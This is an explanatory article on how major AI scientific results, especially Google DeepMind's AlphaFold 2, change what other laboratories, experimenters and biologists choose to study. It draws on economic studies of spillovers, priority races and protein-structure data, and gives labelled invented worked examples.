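# How major scientific AI results change what other organisations research

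## How one organisation's result changes what others work on

Research organisations choose their problems partly in response to what others are doing. When a rival solves a problem, a laboratory may drop it, hurry to finish its own version, or start on work that the solution has made possible. Economists and sociologists have studied such reactions for decades, mostly among university scientists and industrial firms. Since 2020, artificial intelligence (AI) systems have produced important results in structural biology, weather forecasting, materials science, genome design, mathematics and cryptography. These results often came from frontier labs, which are companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that train the most capable general AI models. People at other laboratories, universities, funding bodies and governments then had to decide whether their own plans still made sense.

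An organisation's *research agenda* is the set of problems on which it chooses to spend people, money and computing. An *agenda spillover* occurs when one organisation's result changes another's research agenda. Economists have an older, related term, the *knowledge spillover*. As Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019) explain it in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, a firm that pays for research and development (R&D) cannot keep all of the resulting knowledge to itself, so other firms benefit without paying the full cost.

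A knowledge spillover can occur without a change in research agenda, and vice versa. If a drug company reads a competitor's paper and saves six months on a project it was already running, it has benefited from a spillover but its agenda is the same. If the paper instead persuades the company to close the project, its agenda has changed, although it may have gained nothing. Ordinary adoption of a tool also leaves the agenda unchanged. A biologist who uses AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, to finish a planned structure sooner has changed methods, whereas one who takes up a protein that was previously too hard to study has changed problems. Adopting a tool often leads researchers to a new problem eventually, but a count of its users doesn't show how many have changed what they study.

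### The channels

News that someone has solved a problem is useful even to a group that learns nothing about the method. The mathematician Norbert Wiener made this point about the atomic bomb in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*. He argued that the only secret worth keeping was that such a bomb was possible, and that everybody already knew it. He reckoned that a scientist who knows an answer exists is about halfway to finding it, and he expected other countries to build a bomb within a few years. "Halfway" is a figure of speech, but the effect is plausible, because researchers no longer have to divide their time between looking for a solution and looking for a reason why there is none, and their managers can justify a longer search.

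Such news is more useful to other organisations when they can trust it. In mathematics, the most trustworthy kind is a *formal proof*, written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. Rivals then have little reason to doubt the result, unless the formal statement doesn't match the original problem. When they hear only a rumour, like the one about the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, they have to guess about nearly everything.

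A new tool or dataset changes how much work each problem takes. Economists call a tool a *complement* if it makes other work more worthwhile and a *substitute* if it makes that work unnecessary. A program that predicts protein structures might make experiments unnecessary, or it might give experimenters a better starting point. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that AlphaFold 2 mostly did the latter. Researchers may also move towards problems that the tools handle well. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, review the evidence for this "streetlight effect". They cite a study by Hao and others of papers from 1980 to 2025, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics shrank by 4.63 per cent.

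The effect of a result on other organisations' work depends partly on the terms of access. A developer that releases *open weights* publishes a model's trained parameters, so that others can run and adapt it on their own machines. Under *managed access* the developer gives a tool, dataset or finding only to approved users or for approved purposes. Open weights make follow-on work easier for everybody with suitable computers, while managed access makes it easier only for a few. The rest know that the thing is possible but can't use it, much like Wiener's situation. This gives them a reason to build a *replication model*, an independently trained model that matches one whose code, weights or licence are restricted. Wiener also saw secrecy slow research among those doing classified work. During the war an integral equation that he had helped to solve came up in three military projects at different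 levels of classification. Nobody could carry the solution from one project to another, so in effect three groups had to discover it, with a delay of six months to a year or more.

The threat of being overtaken is a third channel, and in theory it can make a laboratory more cautious as well as more hurried. In the model of Bazzichi and colleagues, firms innovate by combining existing ideas, and each firm chooses how far apart those ideas should be. Distant combinations fail more often but bring larger profits when they succeed, and the profits last until the next innovator displaces the firm. AI makes every combination easier, especially distant ones, which should encourage firms to try them. But it also helps competitors, so each success earns money for a shorter time. Under certain conditions, firms first try more distant combinations as AI takes over more research tasks, then return to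 incremental work past a threshold. This result comes from theory and a numerical simulation, and nobody has yet located the threshold in data.

Researchers who move bring their agendas with them and crowd the fields they enter. In *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran (2015) studied the effects of the emigration of more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians, roughly a tenth of the total, after the Soviet Union collapsed. About a third settled in the United States. Soviet mathematics had been strong in particular areas, so some American mathematicians suddenly had many new colleagues in their fields while others had few. Borjas and Doran sorted publications into 73 fields and tracked each author's topics before and after the influx.

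In their model, adding mathematicians to a field has two opposing effects. It gives everyone there more ideas to build on, which raises their productivity, but it also increases competition for the same problems and posts. The strength of the first effect is θ, and the strength of the second is 1/σ, where σ measures how easily one kind of mathematician can replace another. Competition therefore has a larger effect when work in other fields is a poor replacement for work in this one. If the number of people in Soviet-style fields grows by mS and the number in other fields by mA, the relative productivity of the Soviet-style fields changes by (θ − 1/σ)(mS − mA). When the Soviet-style fields grow faster, their relative productivity rises if θ is larger than 1/σ and falls if it is smaller.

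Crowding had the stronger effect. American mathematicians left the fields that received many émigrés, and newcomers to the profession avoided those fields for two decades. Those who switched fields took longer to produce their next paper than those who stayed. Experienced and highly able mathematicians were less likely to switch. The episode concerns an influx of people rather than a discovery, so it is only indirect evidence about AI results, but it is some of the best evidence that researchers will accept a delay in publishing to avoid competition.

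Funders and regulators can redirect research without changing any scientist's mind about the science. A grant lowers a group's cost of working on a problem, a prize raises the reward, and a restriction on publication can remove most of the reward. In structural biology, for example, federal funding has supported work that ordinary scientific credit would not have produced. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) describes structural-genomics groups as federally funded teams whose mission is to solve the structures of a wide variety of proteins and so make later discoveries easier. Only about 20 per cent of the structures they solve appear in a journal article, compared with more than 80 per cent of those solved by other scientists.

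### Gains from others' knowledge and losses to rivals

When one firm makes a discovery, another may benefit by learning from it or suffer by losing customers. Often both happen, and the second firm's profits show only the net effect. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, separated the two effects by measuring how close firms were in technology and, separately, in product markets.

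Closeness in technology comes from patents. For each firm they worked out the share of its patents in every technology class, and then correlated these shares between each pair of firms. The measure is 0 for two firms with no class in common and 1 for two firms with identical shares. The knowledge available to firm i is then the sum of every other firm's accumulated R&D, each weighted by its closeness to i:

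SPILLTECH(i) = Σ TECH(i, j) × G(j), for all firms j other than i,

where TECH is the closeness and G the stock of R&D. Closeness in the product market uses the same arithmetic on the firms' sales across industries. If firm A spends more on research, firm B should gain if it patents in the same technologies. It should lose if it sells the same products but makes them with different technology.

A shared shock, such as a surge in demand, may raise both research spending and performance at firms that use similar technology. To account for this, Bloom and colleagues used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which make research cheaper for reasons unrelated to such shocks. They found that US firms gained from other firms' research in similar technology and lost from research by product-market rivals, but the gains were clearly larger. The return to society from R&D was at least twice the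 return to the firm that paid for it. Lucking and colleagues extended the data to 2015 and estimated a social return of 58 per cent and a private return of 14 per cent.

Those figures are the standard argument for public support of research, but they do not show how research agendas change. Lucking and colleagues studied market value, patents, productivity and research spending, none of which shows what a firm's researchers were working on. They did find somewhat stronger evidence than the earlier study that one firm's research spending encourages another's. Two frontier labs that train similar models and sell them to the same customers are close in both technology and market, so one lab's success gives the other a useful idea and also threatens its business.

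### A rule for entering, staying or leaving

A simple calculation shows how the channels can push different organisations in different directions. Let q be the chance that a group solves a problem, and f the chance that it comes first if it does. Let V1 and V2 be the values of coming first and second, and c the cost of trying. Then

expected value = q[f·V1 + (1 − f)·V2] − c.

The group should work on the problem if this figure is positive and higher than the figure for its next-best project. Proof that the problem can be solved raises q, a good tool raises q or lowers c, and a strong rival lowers f.

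The numbers in the table are invented. Coming first is worth 100, coming second 10, and the attempt costs 8.

| Situation | q | f | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab without rivals | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| The same lab after a rumour of success elsewhere | 0.6 | 0.5 | 25 |
| A small group after the same rumour | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| Any group after someone publishes the solution | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Before the rumour, the problem is barely worth the lab's time. Afterwards, the lab expects 0.6 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10) − 8 = 25, even though it now has an even chance of losing the race. The rumour both raises q to 0.6 and brings competition. The higher q alone would have raised the value to 52, while competition alone would have lowered it to −2.5 and made the lab leave. The small group faces the same problem with the same odds of solving it, but has almost no chance of being first. If its next-best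 project is worth 5, it switches to that.

After publication the value returns to 2, so a group with a better option will take it. In practice publication also changes c, because other groups can copy the solution, and V2, because a second solution is worth less each month.

The rule assumes that a group cannot improve its odds by working harder, that there is only one prize, and that nobody values the problem for its own sake. Its most fragile assumption is that second place is worth 10. If second place were worth about 17.5, the small group would be indifferent between staying and leaving, and above that it should stay.

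### What second place is worth

Theorists who model innovation races usually assume that the loser gets nothing. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) tested that assumption on *priority races*, in which most of the credit is supposed to go to whoever announces a result first. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where scientists must deposit a protein structure before they publish it. The data stay hidden until release, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein looked for cases where two teams had deposited structures of the same or a very similar protein before either was released. Each team had therefore finished without seeing the other's structure, and the one whose structure was released first had "scooped" the other. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017.

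In one case, a team at Leiden University collected its data seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But Irvine deposited its structure a week earlier and released it two months earlier. Irvine published in *Science* and Leiden in the *Journal of Molecular Biology*. Over five years, the Irvine paper received 52 citations and the Leiden paper 39.

That race was fairly typical. On average, the losing paper received 21 per cent fewer citations than the winner, or 44 per cent of the pair's total, and was 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. Teams from top universities won slightly more often than they lost, but adjusting for the teams' records changed the citation estimate only a little. Most of the penalty came from editors' decisions, since the gap shrank to 4 per cent among papers in the same journal. Papers released within a month of each other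 did equally well, while a losing paper released eight months after the winner received about half as many citations.

If citations stood for value, V2 in the invented example would be 79 instead of 10, and the small group would expect about 40, so it would have no reason to leave. But scientists expect being scooped to do more damage than that. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who on average predicted a 59 per cent penalty if a competitor published first. They also put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27 per cent, while data from the archive suggest 3 per cent. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025) that scientists "think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not". Only 9 per cent of those invited answered the survey, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. Still, these beliefs matter because people choose projects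 based on the odds they believe in. Even a 59 per cent penalty, however, would leave the small group with about 18, well above its alternative, so leaving would be justified only if it risked something harsher than lost citations.

Scooped scientists received 20 per cent fewer citations to their later work, and scooped novices received 34 per cent fewer. Five years on, scooped scientists were about 6 per cent less likely to be depositing structures, which suggests that some had moved to other problems. Reputation also affected how citations were divided. When a well-known lab beat an obscure one, it received 65 per cent of the pair's citations, but an obscure lab that beat a well-known one received only 46 per cent. An obscure lab may therefore have more reason to fear a well-known rival than the average figures suggest.

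The best evidence about research agendas comes from races in which the losing team learned of the winner's result before finishing its own work. Hill and Stein identified 1,778 such cases. These teams took 1.4 years longer from experiment to deposit than teams that had already deposited when they learned of the winner's result. They put more structures into their papers, and their titles referred less often to "structure" and more often to function or mechanism. They were also more likely to use the winner's structure as a template for solving their own. They therefore learned from the winner's work and changed direction within the same project. However, the archive doesn't include teams that gave up before depositing anything.

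It is uncertain how far this applies elsewhere. Hill and Stein point out that a second experiment has some value as a check on the first, and that scooped papers may attract less attention in a theoretical field such as pure mathematics. A second proof of a famous theorem that uses much the same method may well be worth close to the 10 in the invented example. Companies may also be competing for customers or investment, which citations do not measure.

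Racing also affects the speed and quality of the work. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would attract. Proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60 per cent more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th. Scientists finished their structures more than two months faster, but the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality on objective measures of how well the model fits the experimental data.

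The link between a protein's promise and poor quality was weaker in the structural-genomics groups' work, which suggests that the difficulty of solving important proteins doesn't fully explain it. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment across several sciences in which they randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. Researchers who thought they were in a tight race said they would work faster and run fewer checks. Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality, but usually by repeating the whole experiment, at around $120,000 each time. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. A race can therefore affect what other teams work on long after it ends, because some of them repeat its experiments.

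### Telling influence from coincidence

A laboratory that announces a result in May has not necessarily followed one that announced similar work in March. In the protein races, Leiden released its work after Irvine but had begun its experiments earlier. Wiener's three military projects needed the same equation at about the same time, although secrecy kept them apart. Groups with the same training, computers and literature will often arrive at the same problem independently.

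In *Innovation Policies*, a lecture on R&D spillovers, Van Reenen (2022) notes that measuring how a firm's own research affects its performance is hard, and that measuring the effect of other firms' research is harder, because in principle every firm may influence every other. Researchers who want to make a causal claim therefore look for an unplanned shock that affected some groups more than others, such as the fall of the Soviet Union, which Borjas and Doran used.

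The usual way to measure the effect of such a shock is *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in an exposed group with the change in a less exposed group over the same period. Suppose that papers on exposed topics rise from 10 a year to 16, while papers on less exposed topics rise from 20 to 23. The estimated effect is 6 − 3 = 3 papers a year. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the shock. Hill and Stein applied the method to AlphaFold 2, which in 2021 gave biologists predicted structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins almost at once. Fewer than 7 per cent of the roughly 600,000 proteins in their sample already had an experimental structure. The prediction added little for those proteins, which makes them a natural comparison group for the rest.

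It is usually hard to tell whether one frontier lab's result changed what the others work on, because there are only a few labs, they hear the same news within hours, and none is clearly less exposed to it and so useful as a comparison. If the labs had all begun hiring mathematicians before a rival proved a theorem, their later announcements would look the same whether the theorem sped up the hiring or changed nothing. Records that predate the result, such as grant applications, job advertisements or registered plans, are better evidence because they show what a group already intended to do. Accounts from the people who made the decision are also some evidence, though a company may prefer to say that it had the idea first.

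## AlphaFold 2: a free tool and the proteins biologists chose to study

Proteins carry out most of a cell's functions, such as speeding up reactions and copying genetic information. Each one is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 standard kinds, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. This shape largely determines what the protein can do. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. They therefore know the sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins but have found the shapes of fewer than 0.1 per cent by experiment.

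The *protein folding problem* is to work out a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence alone. Checking every possible shape isn't feasible. Hill and Stein cite a 1969 calculation by the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal, in which a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. A protein that tried 10¹³ of them every second would need longer than the age of the universe to try them all.

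### The contest and the release

In 1994 computational biologists started a contest called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). Every two years, entrants predict protein shapes that experimenters have determined but not yet made public, and assessors compare the two. The main score, from 0 to 100, is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a prediction puts close enough to their true positions. Assessors regarded a score of 90 as equal to experimental accuracy. Until 2016 the winner's average rarely passed 40. Google DeepMind's first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in November 2020. John Moult, who founded the contest, said the problem was "in some sense" solved.

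AlphaFold 2 works largely from evolutionary evidence. It compares a protein's sequence with related sequences from other species and looks for pairs of positions that tend to mutate together, which suggests that they lie close to each other in the folded protein. A neural network then uses this evidence to predict the complete structure. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 experimental structures from the Protein Data Bank and on some of its own confident predictions for proteins whose structures nobody had solved. The program also gives each amino acid a confidence score out of 100. These scores tend to be lower for proteins with few known relatives and for loose or disordered regions (Mohnen and Gans, 2026, *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*).

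DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 2 in July 2021. That month it also opened a free database with the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, starting with about 365,000 predicted structures, including those of almost every human protein. By July 2022 the database held more than 200 million structures. They left out viral proteins for safety reasons, according to Hill and Stein. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold 2. The other half went to David Baker of the University of Washington for designing new proteins by computer.

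Baker's group was also one of the first to respond. After the 2020 contest it was unclear when DeepMind would share its program, so the group built its own, RoseTTAFold, using what DeepMind had said publicly about its method. RoseTTAFold and AlphaFold 2 both came out in July 2021. DeepMind had published the code for running AlphaFold 2 but not for training it, and a consortium led from Columbia University later trained a replication model, OpenFold, and published both sets of code. Researchers at Meta built ESMFold, which uses a language model of protein sequences instead of gathering related sequences for each prediction. They used it to predict more than 600 million structures for proteins known only from DNA collected in bulk from the environment (*The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, 2026).

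Rival laboratories changed their staff as well as their software. Hill and Stein describe a 2024 study by Gabriel Cavalli of academic groups already working on structure prediction when the first AlphaFold appeared in 2018. The groups led by life scientists responded by hiring more computer scientists.

### Experimenters carried on

Scientists who solve protein structures by experiment kept up their output after AlphaFold 2's release in July 2021, though they had seemed to have the most to lose from it. Hill and Stein counted 61,638 structures that scientists deposited in the Protein Data Bank between 2017 and early 2024, leaving out mass deposits of near-identical structures and proteins from the Covid-19 virus. The quarterly total did not fall after the release and may have risen slightly. By the end of the period, more than 60 per cent of new deposits relied on data collected after the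 release, so laboratories were not just finishing old projects. *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* kept publishing such work at about the same rate.

The average AlphaFold 2 confidence score of the proteins that experimenters solved fell by only about one point, while scores typically vary by more than ten. This suggests that experimenters made little shift towards proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicts badly, where their skills are more useful. Hill and Stein note a contrary result from Jerry Qian (2026), who compared proteins within narrow classes and found that structural biologists moved away from those with average confidence above 90, especially when few other researchers needed the structure.

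The clearest change was in how biologists worked. About three-quarters of the structures came from X-ray crystallography, in which scientists grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and work out the protein's shape from the scattered rays. The last step is much easier if they can start from the structure of a similar protein, a technique called *molecular replacement*. As a rule of thumb, the two proteins should share at least 30 per cent of their sequence. Before AlphaFold 2, the starting structure had to come from an earlier experiment.

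A predicted structure can now serve as the starting point for molecular replacement. Before the release, slightly under half of crystallography projects on proteins with no detectable similarity to any solved protein used this method, and the share rose by 21 percentage points afterwards. By early 2024, more than half of the molecular-replacement projects on proteins without a close solved relative were reported to have started from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about 10 per cent of those on proteins with a close solved relative. This is good evidence that experimenters changed their methods, but it doesn't show that they chose different problems.

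There are also scientific reasons to keep running experiments. Hill and Stein cite a comparison by Terwilliger and others (2024) of about 100 predictions with experimental structures, in which roughly 10 per cent of the amino acids placed with very high confidence were in meaningfully wrong positions. AlphaFold 2 also usually predicts a protein's default shape, but a biologist may want to know its shape when a drug is attached or in more acidic surroundings. Some proteins switch between two stable shapes, and *Classifying Metamorphic versus Single-Fold Proteins with Statistical Learning and AlphaFold2* (2025) notes that the program finds only one of them by default. A drug designed for that shape might not work on the other. Hill and Stein also consider a non-scientific explanation, that many experimenters have tenure and would rather continue the work they trained for, even if it has become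 less useful.

### More papers on proteins that nobody had solved

Many more biologists use structures than solve them, and their choices of which proteins to study give the best evidence of an agenda spillover. Hill and Stein studied 546,646 proteins from Swiss-Prot, a database whose curators link each protein to the main papers about it. They excluded papers that report structures, to count only research on other questions. The comparison group is the roughly 8 per cent of proteins that had an experimental structure before July 2021. AlphaFold 2 supplied the first structures for the rest.

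The two groups were very different to begin with. Between 2017 and 2020 the average solved protein gained 4.8 papers and the average unsolved one about 0.6. It would make little sense to expect both to add the same number of papers in later years, so Hill and Stein assumed instead that they would have grown at the same rate. They estimate the ratio

(unsolved after ÷ unsolved before) ÷ (solved after ÷ solved before).

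The estimated ratios range from 1.16 to 1.25, where 1 would mean no effect. This corresponds to an increase of 16 to 25 per cent for unsolved proteins relative to solved ones. By 2024 the gap had reached 35 to 40 per cent. Papers on protein function increased first, while those on disease and on interactions between proteins began to rise around 2023.

The estimated effect is relative, because the coefficients imply that fewer papers were recorded each year after 2021 than before for both groups, about 39 per cent fewer for solved proteins and about 29 per cent fewer for unsolved ones. Much of the fall may be due to the time Swiss-Prot's curators take to add new papers. But if they catch up faster on proteins that have recently become interesting, part of the estimated effect comes from the curators' choices.

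Hill and Stein also checked whether papers cited the main AlphaFold publications. By 2024 about 2 per cent of protein papers did, and the rate was around 50 per cent higher, or about 3 per cent, for papers on unsolved proteins. The higher rate fits their explanation, but the citing papers can't account for all of the increase. Even if none of them would have existed without AlphaFold, they would add only about 3 per cent to the number of papers on unsolved proteins. The rest must come from researchers who used the predictions without citing them, from indirect influence or from some other cause.

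Two further checks support the direction of the result but leave its size uncertain. When Hill and Stein counted a protein as solved if somebody had solved a relative with at least 30 per cent of the same sequence, the estimate fell to between 7 and 17 per cent. DeepMind's database has no predictions for proteins shorter than 15 amino acids, so they also compared very short proteins on either side of that limit. Research on those with a prediction grew far more, but the estimate for 2024 could lie anywhere between a 2-fold and a 200-fold relative increase. In Hill and Stein's draft of March 2026, papers on unsolved proteins were already growing slightly faster than papers on solved ones before AlphaFold 2, and they had to adjust for that trend. With the sample and definitions of the April version, the earlier trend is nearly flat.

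Early drug research did not show the same shift. Hill and Stein used ChEMBL, a public database that records tests of whether small molecules bind to particular proteins, and estimated a relative increase of 2 per cent for unsolved proteins. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 22 per cent to a rise of about 34 per cent, so an effect as large as the one on papers remains possible. Drug companies also keep many of their tests private. A delay would still make sense, because a company usually wants evidence that a protein contributes to a disease before it tests thousands of molecules against it, and a predicted shape doesn't provide that evidence.

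### More structures of familiar proteins

Mohnen and Gans returned to the experimental archive with a different comparison. AlphaFold 2 made a prediction for almost every protein in their sample, but some predictions are much more useful than others. For each of 530,495 proteins they calculated *coverage*, the share of its amino acids with a confidence score of at least 70, and asked whether deposits changed more where coverage was high. In simplified form, their model for protein p in year t is

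expected deposits(p, t) = exp[a(p) + b(t) + β × coverage(p) × after(t) + controls(p, t)],

where a(p) captures everything permanent about the protein, b(t) captures whatever affected all proteins in that year, and after(t) is 1 from 2022 onwards and 0 before. The controls allow the trend after the release to differ with traits such as a protein's length, the size of its family and how much attention it had already received.

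In data up to 2025, deposits were an estimated 41 per cent higher for a fully covered protein than they would have been with no coverage. For proteins that already had a structure before 2017, the estimated increase was 64 per cent. Few proteins have coverage near zero, so comparing the top and bottom quarters by coverage is more realistic. That comparison gives increases of 14 and 21 per cent respectively.

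First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase. The estimate is in fact a fall of 31 per cent, but Mohnen and Gans treat it with caution, because a similar test on earlier years also found a decline. Laboratories had been solving the easier proteins first for a long time. The first structures that did appear tended to be of proteins with a solved relative nearby. If D is the distance to the nearest protein solved before 2017, measured along a tree of sequence similarity, full coverage changes the yearly chance of a first structure by about

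0.4 − 0.4 × D percentage points,

from a base of 0.2. At D = 0.5 the chance doubles to 0.4 per cent, and at D = 1.25 it halves to 0.1 per cent.

The mix of structures changed too. Deposits that showed a protein in a new shape rose by 41 per cent, and those that included a biologically relevant partner molecule rose by 22 per cent. First structures from a family of similar sequences fell by 49 per cent, and structures with a new fold fell by 62 per cent. Mohnen and Gans argue that a good prediction reduces the value of experiments that would mainly reveal a protein's basic shape, but makes it cheaper to run experiments that need that shape to study something else, such as how a drug attaches. On their account, AlphaFold 2 is a substitute for some experiments and a complement to others, even on the same protein.

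### Why the studies disagree

Two other studies suggest that experimenters became more willing to study unfamiliar proteins. In *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) tracked 245,396 experimental structures and found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold 2's release. The change was concentrated in studies that cited AlphaFold 2 and in proteins with high-confidence predictions. They also examined 248,191 papers by researchers who use structures, and found more work on genes without an experimental structure and on neglected human genes.

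*AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), a report for the Innovation Growth Lab, followed researchers and laboratories rather than proteins. Those whose work built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45 to 49 per cent more experimental structures than others in structural biology. Their structures tended to be more unusual but less sharply resolved.

| Study | What it counts | Comparison | Main result |
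|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | Experimental structures | Before and after the release | No fall |
| Hill and Stein | Papers on other questions | Unsolved and solved proteins | 16–25% relative rise for unsolved proteins |
| Mohnen and Gans | Experimental structures | Proteins with more and less useful predictions | 41% rise at full coverage, but no rise in first structures |
| Sun and colleagues | Novelty of structures and papers | Before and after the release | Decline in novelty stopped |
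| Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | Structures per researcher or laboratory | Users and non-users | 45–49% more among users |

The flat total and the 41 per cent rise are compatible. Suppose scientists deposit 100 structures a year of fully covered proteins and 100 of proteins with no coverage. If these numbers change to 117 and 83, deposits for covered proteins have risen 41 per cent relative to the others, but the total is still 200. Because b(t) absorbs any change common to all proteins, Mohnen and Gans's model can't be used to estimate how much the total grew. Timing may also explain part of the difference. Their estimated effect grows each year after 2021 and is largest in 2025, whereas Hill and Stein's count of deposits ends in early 2024.

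The 41 per cent figure also depends on the controls. In the raw data, total deposits rose most for the proteins with the *lowest* coverage. Mohnen and Gans attribute this to improvements in cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen proteins and made large proteins and those embedded in membranes easier to study. Those proteins tend to have low coverage, so the explanation is reasonable, but the sign of the result still changes with the adjustment. The result for familiar proteins is more robust, because their deposits rose most in the highest-coverage quarter even before adjustment.

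Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say that their figure is an association. They matched researchers on their earlier records, but a laboratory that wins a large grant may both try AlphaFold 2 and solve more structures. They also identified users by citations, which show that a group knew about the tool but not how much it relied on it. If AlphaFold 2 had caused a 45 per cent increase in a large part of the field, Hill and Stein should have seen the field's total output rise. More likely, the users were a small group, or they would have solved more structures anyway.

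Other work suggests that this kind of selection is common. Hill and Stein report a finding by Zhengyi Yu (2026) that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt the program, and that this widened the citation gap between them and less-cited colleagues. However, Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou (2025), in *AI-qualizing Science*, found benefits for researchers at lower-ranked universities, judged by their share of papers in top journals. Both findings could be right if the main beneficiaries were productive researchers at lower-ranked universities. AlphaFold 2 is free but still takes skill to use, and *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) notes that experimental scientists without bioinformatics training have often struggled with it.

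The conflict over novelty is harder to resolve. Sun and colleagues found a move towards novel proteins mainly where predictions were good, but Mohnen and Gans found no increase in first structures there, and fewer from unexplored families. The studies may disagree partly because "novel" has several meanings. For example, a protein can be new to the archive even if scientists solved a close relative decades ago. The studies also use different baselines, which matters because a decline that levels off looks like an improvement on the past even if the most remote proteins gain nothing.

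### One protein in four studies

Andrea Pauli's laboratory found that Bouncer, a protein on the surface of zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilisation, but didn't know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's prediction led the team to propose that the sperm protein Tmem81 and two others form a complex that recognises Bouncer. Nobody had solved the structure of Tmem81 or known that it had any part in reproduction. The team tested the idea in further experiments and published it in *Cell* in 2024.

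For Hill and Stein, the work on Tmem81 is an example of broadening, because biologists took up a protein that previously had no structure. The amount of broadening measured depends on how papers are counted. Swiss-Prot's curators linked this paper to eight proteins, so Tmem81 is credited with one paper if every link counts, one-eighth of a paper if the credit is split among the proteins, and none if only single-protein papers count. Any of the eight that already had a structure gets the same credit, which raises the comparison group's total.

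Sun and colleagues, who looked for research on genes without an experimental structure, would probably also count the paper as expansion. Mohnen and Gans count deposits, so Tmem81 adds nothing to their total until somebody solves its structure by experiment.

Suppose that a laboratory now solves the structure of Tmem81, using the prediction as a starting point. Tmem81 is new to the archive, so the deposit counts as a first structure. Mohnen and Gans would say that it fills in known territory if scientists have already solved a close relative, and that it extends the map if they have solved nothing else in its family. The same laboratory then solves Tmem81 attached to its partner proteins. Biologists might find this second structure more interesting, since it would show how the complex fits together, but Mohnen and Gans would class it as deepening, because the archive already contains the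 protein. Hill and Stein's count of deposits would go up by two. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson would credit both structures to a user of AlphaFold 2 if the laboratory had cited it.

None of these classifications is wrong, but they measure different things. There is fairly good evidence that biologists who use structures moved towards neglected proteins. Those who solve structures seem to have put most of their added effort into learning more about familiar proteins, and it is unclear whether AlphaFold 2 has reduced work on the most remote ones.

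This doesn't contradict Hao and others (2026), who found that the range of topics shrank with the use of AI. They looked at AI across the sciences, where most tools work best on subjects that already have plenty of data. AlphaFold 2 is unusual because it gave researchers new information about almost every protein at once, including many that nobody was studying. Their finding also rests on comparing AI users with non-users, and people who take up AI may already have preferred crowded topics.

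An older tool shows how existing data can limit which proteins researchers study. Soomi Kim (2025) studied Phaser, software from the 2000s that made molecular replacement much easier. Because Phaser needed the known structure of a related protein, Kim could separate the proteins it helped with from those it did not. AlphaFold 2 removed most of that restriction, yet Mohnen and Gans still found new structures clustering near old ones, which suggests that technical limits were not the only reason. Laboratories also choose proteins because they have worked on similar ones before, or because a disease or a drug makes them important.

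### Today's experiments as tomorrow's training data

The choice of experiments also affects new models, because developers train them on the archive that experimenters fill. *AlphaFold Database Debiasing for Robust Inverse Folding*, a 2025 paper on protein design, says that later models such as AlphaFold 3 have reportedly trained partly on AlphaFold 2's predictions. Predictions can't replace measurements of proteins that AlphaFold 2 gets wrong, so researchers still have to determine those structures by experiment.

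Mohnen and Gans describe this as an *externality*, a benefit or cost that falls on people other than those who make a decision. A laboratory that solves a protein from an unexplored family helps whoever trains the next model, but receives little of that benefit itself. Let π be what an experiment is worth to the laboratory now, τ its value as data for later models, and θ the share of τ that the laboratory or its funder takes into account. Then

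value to the laboratory = π + θτ,

value to society = π + τ,

and the difference, (1 − θ)τ, is the reward that the laboratory is missing.

In this invented example, θ is 0.1. AlphaFold 2 makes it easier to study a familiar protein with a drug attached, so π for that study rises from 7 to 10. It also reveals part of what a first structure from the unexplored family would have shown, so π for that family falls from 9 to 8.

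| Experiment | π before | π after | τ | Laboratory's value after | Society's value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar protein with a drug attached | 7 | 10 | 2 | 10.2 | 12 |
| First structure in an unexplored family | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8.8 | 16 |

Before AlphaFold 2, the laboratory would have chosen the unexplored family, which scored 9.8 against 7.2 for the familiar protein. Afterwards it chooses the familiar protein, although society would gain more from studying the unexplored family. If many laboratories make the same choice, the archive grows faster but includes fewer proteins from unexplored families, and the next model may be weak on the same proteins as AlphaFold 2.

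Whether this is a real loss depends on τ, which nobody has measured. Newer models are designed to predict how proteins change shape and bind to other molecules, and they need the kinds of structure that became more common. If the drug-bound structure in the example had a τ of 7, its value to society would be 17, and the laboratory would be making the right choice. Mohnen and Gans accept this. They show that the mix of data has shifted, but do not claim that later models will be worse or that society has lost overall.

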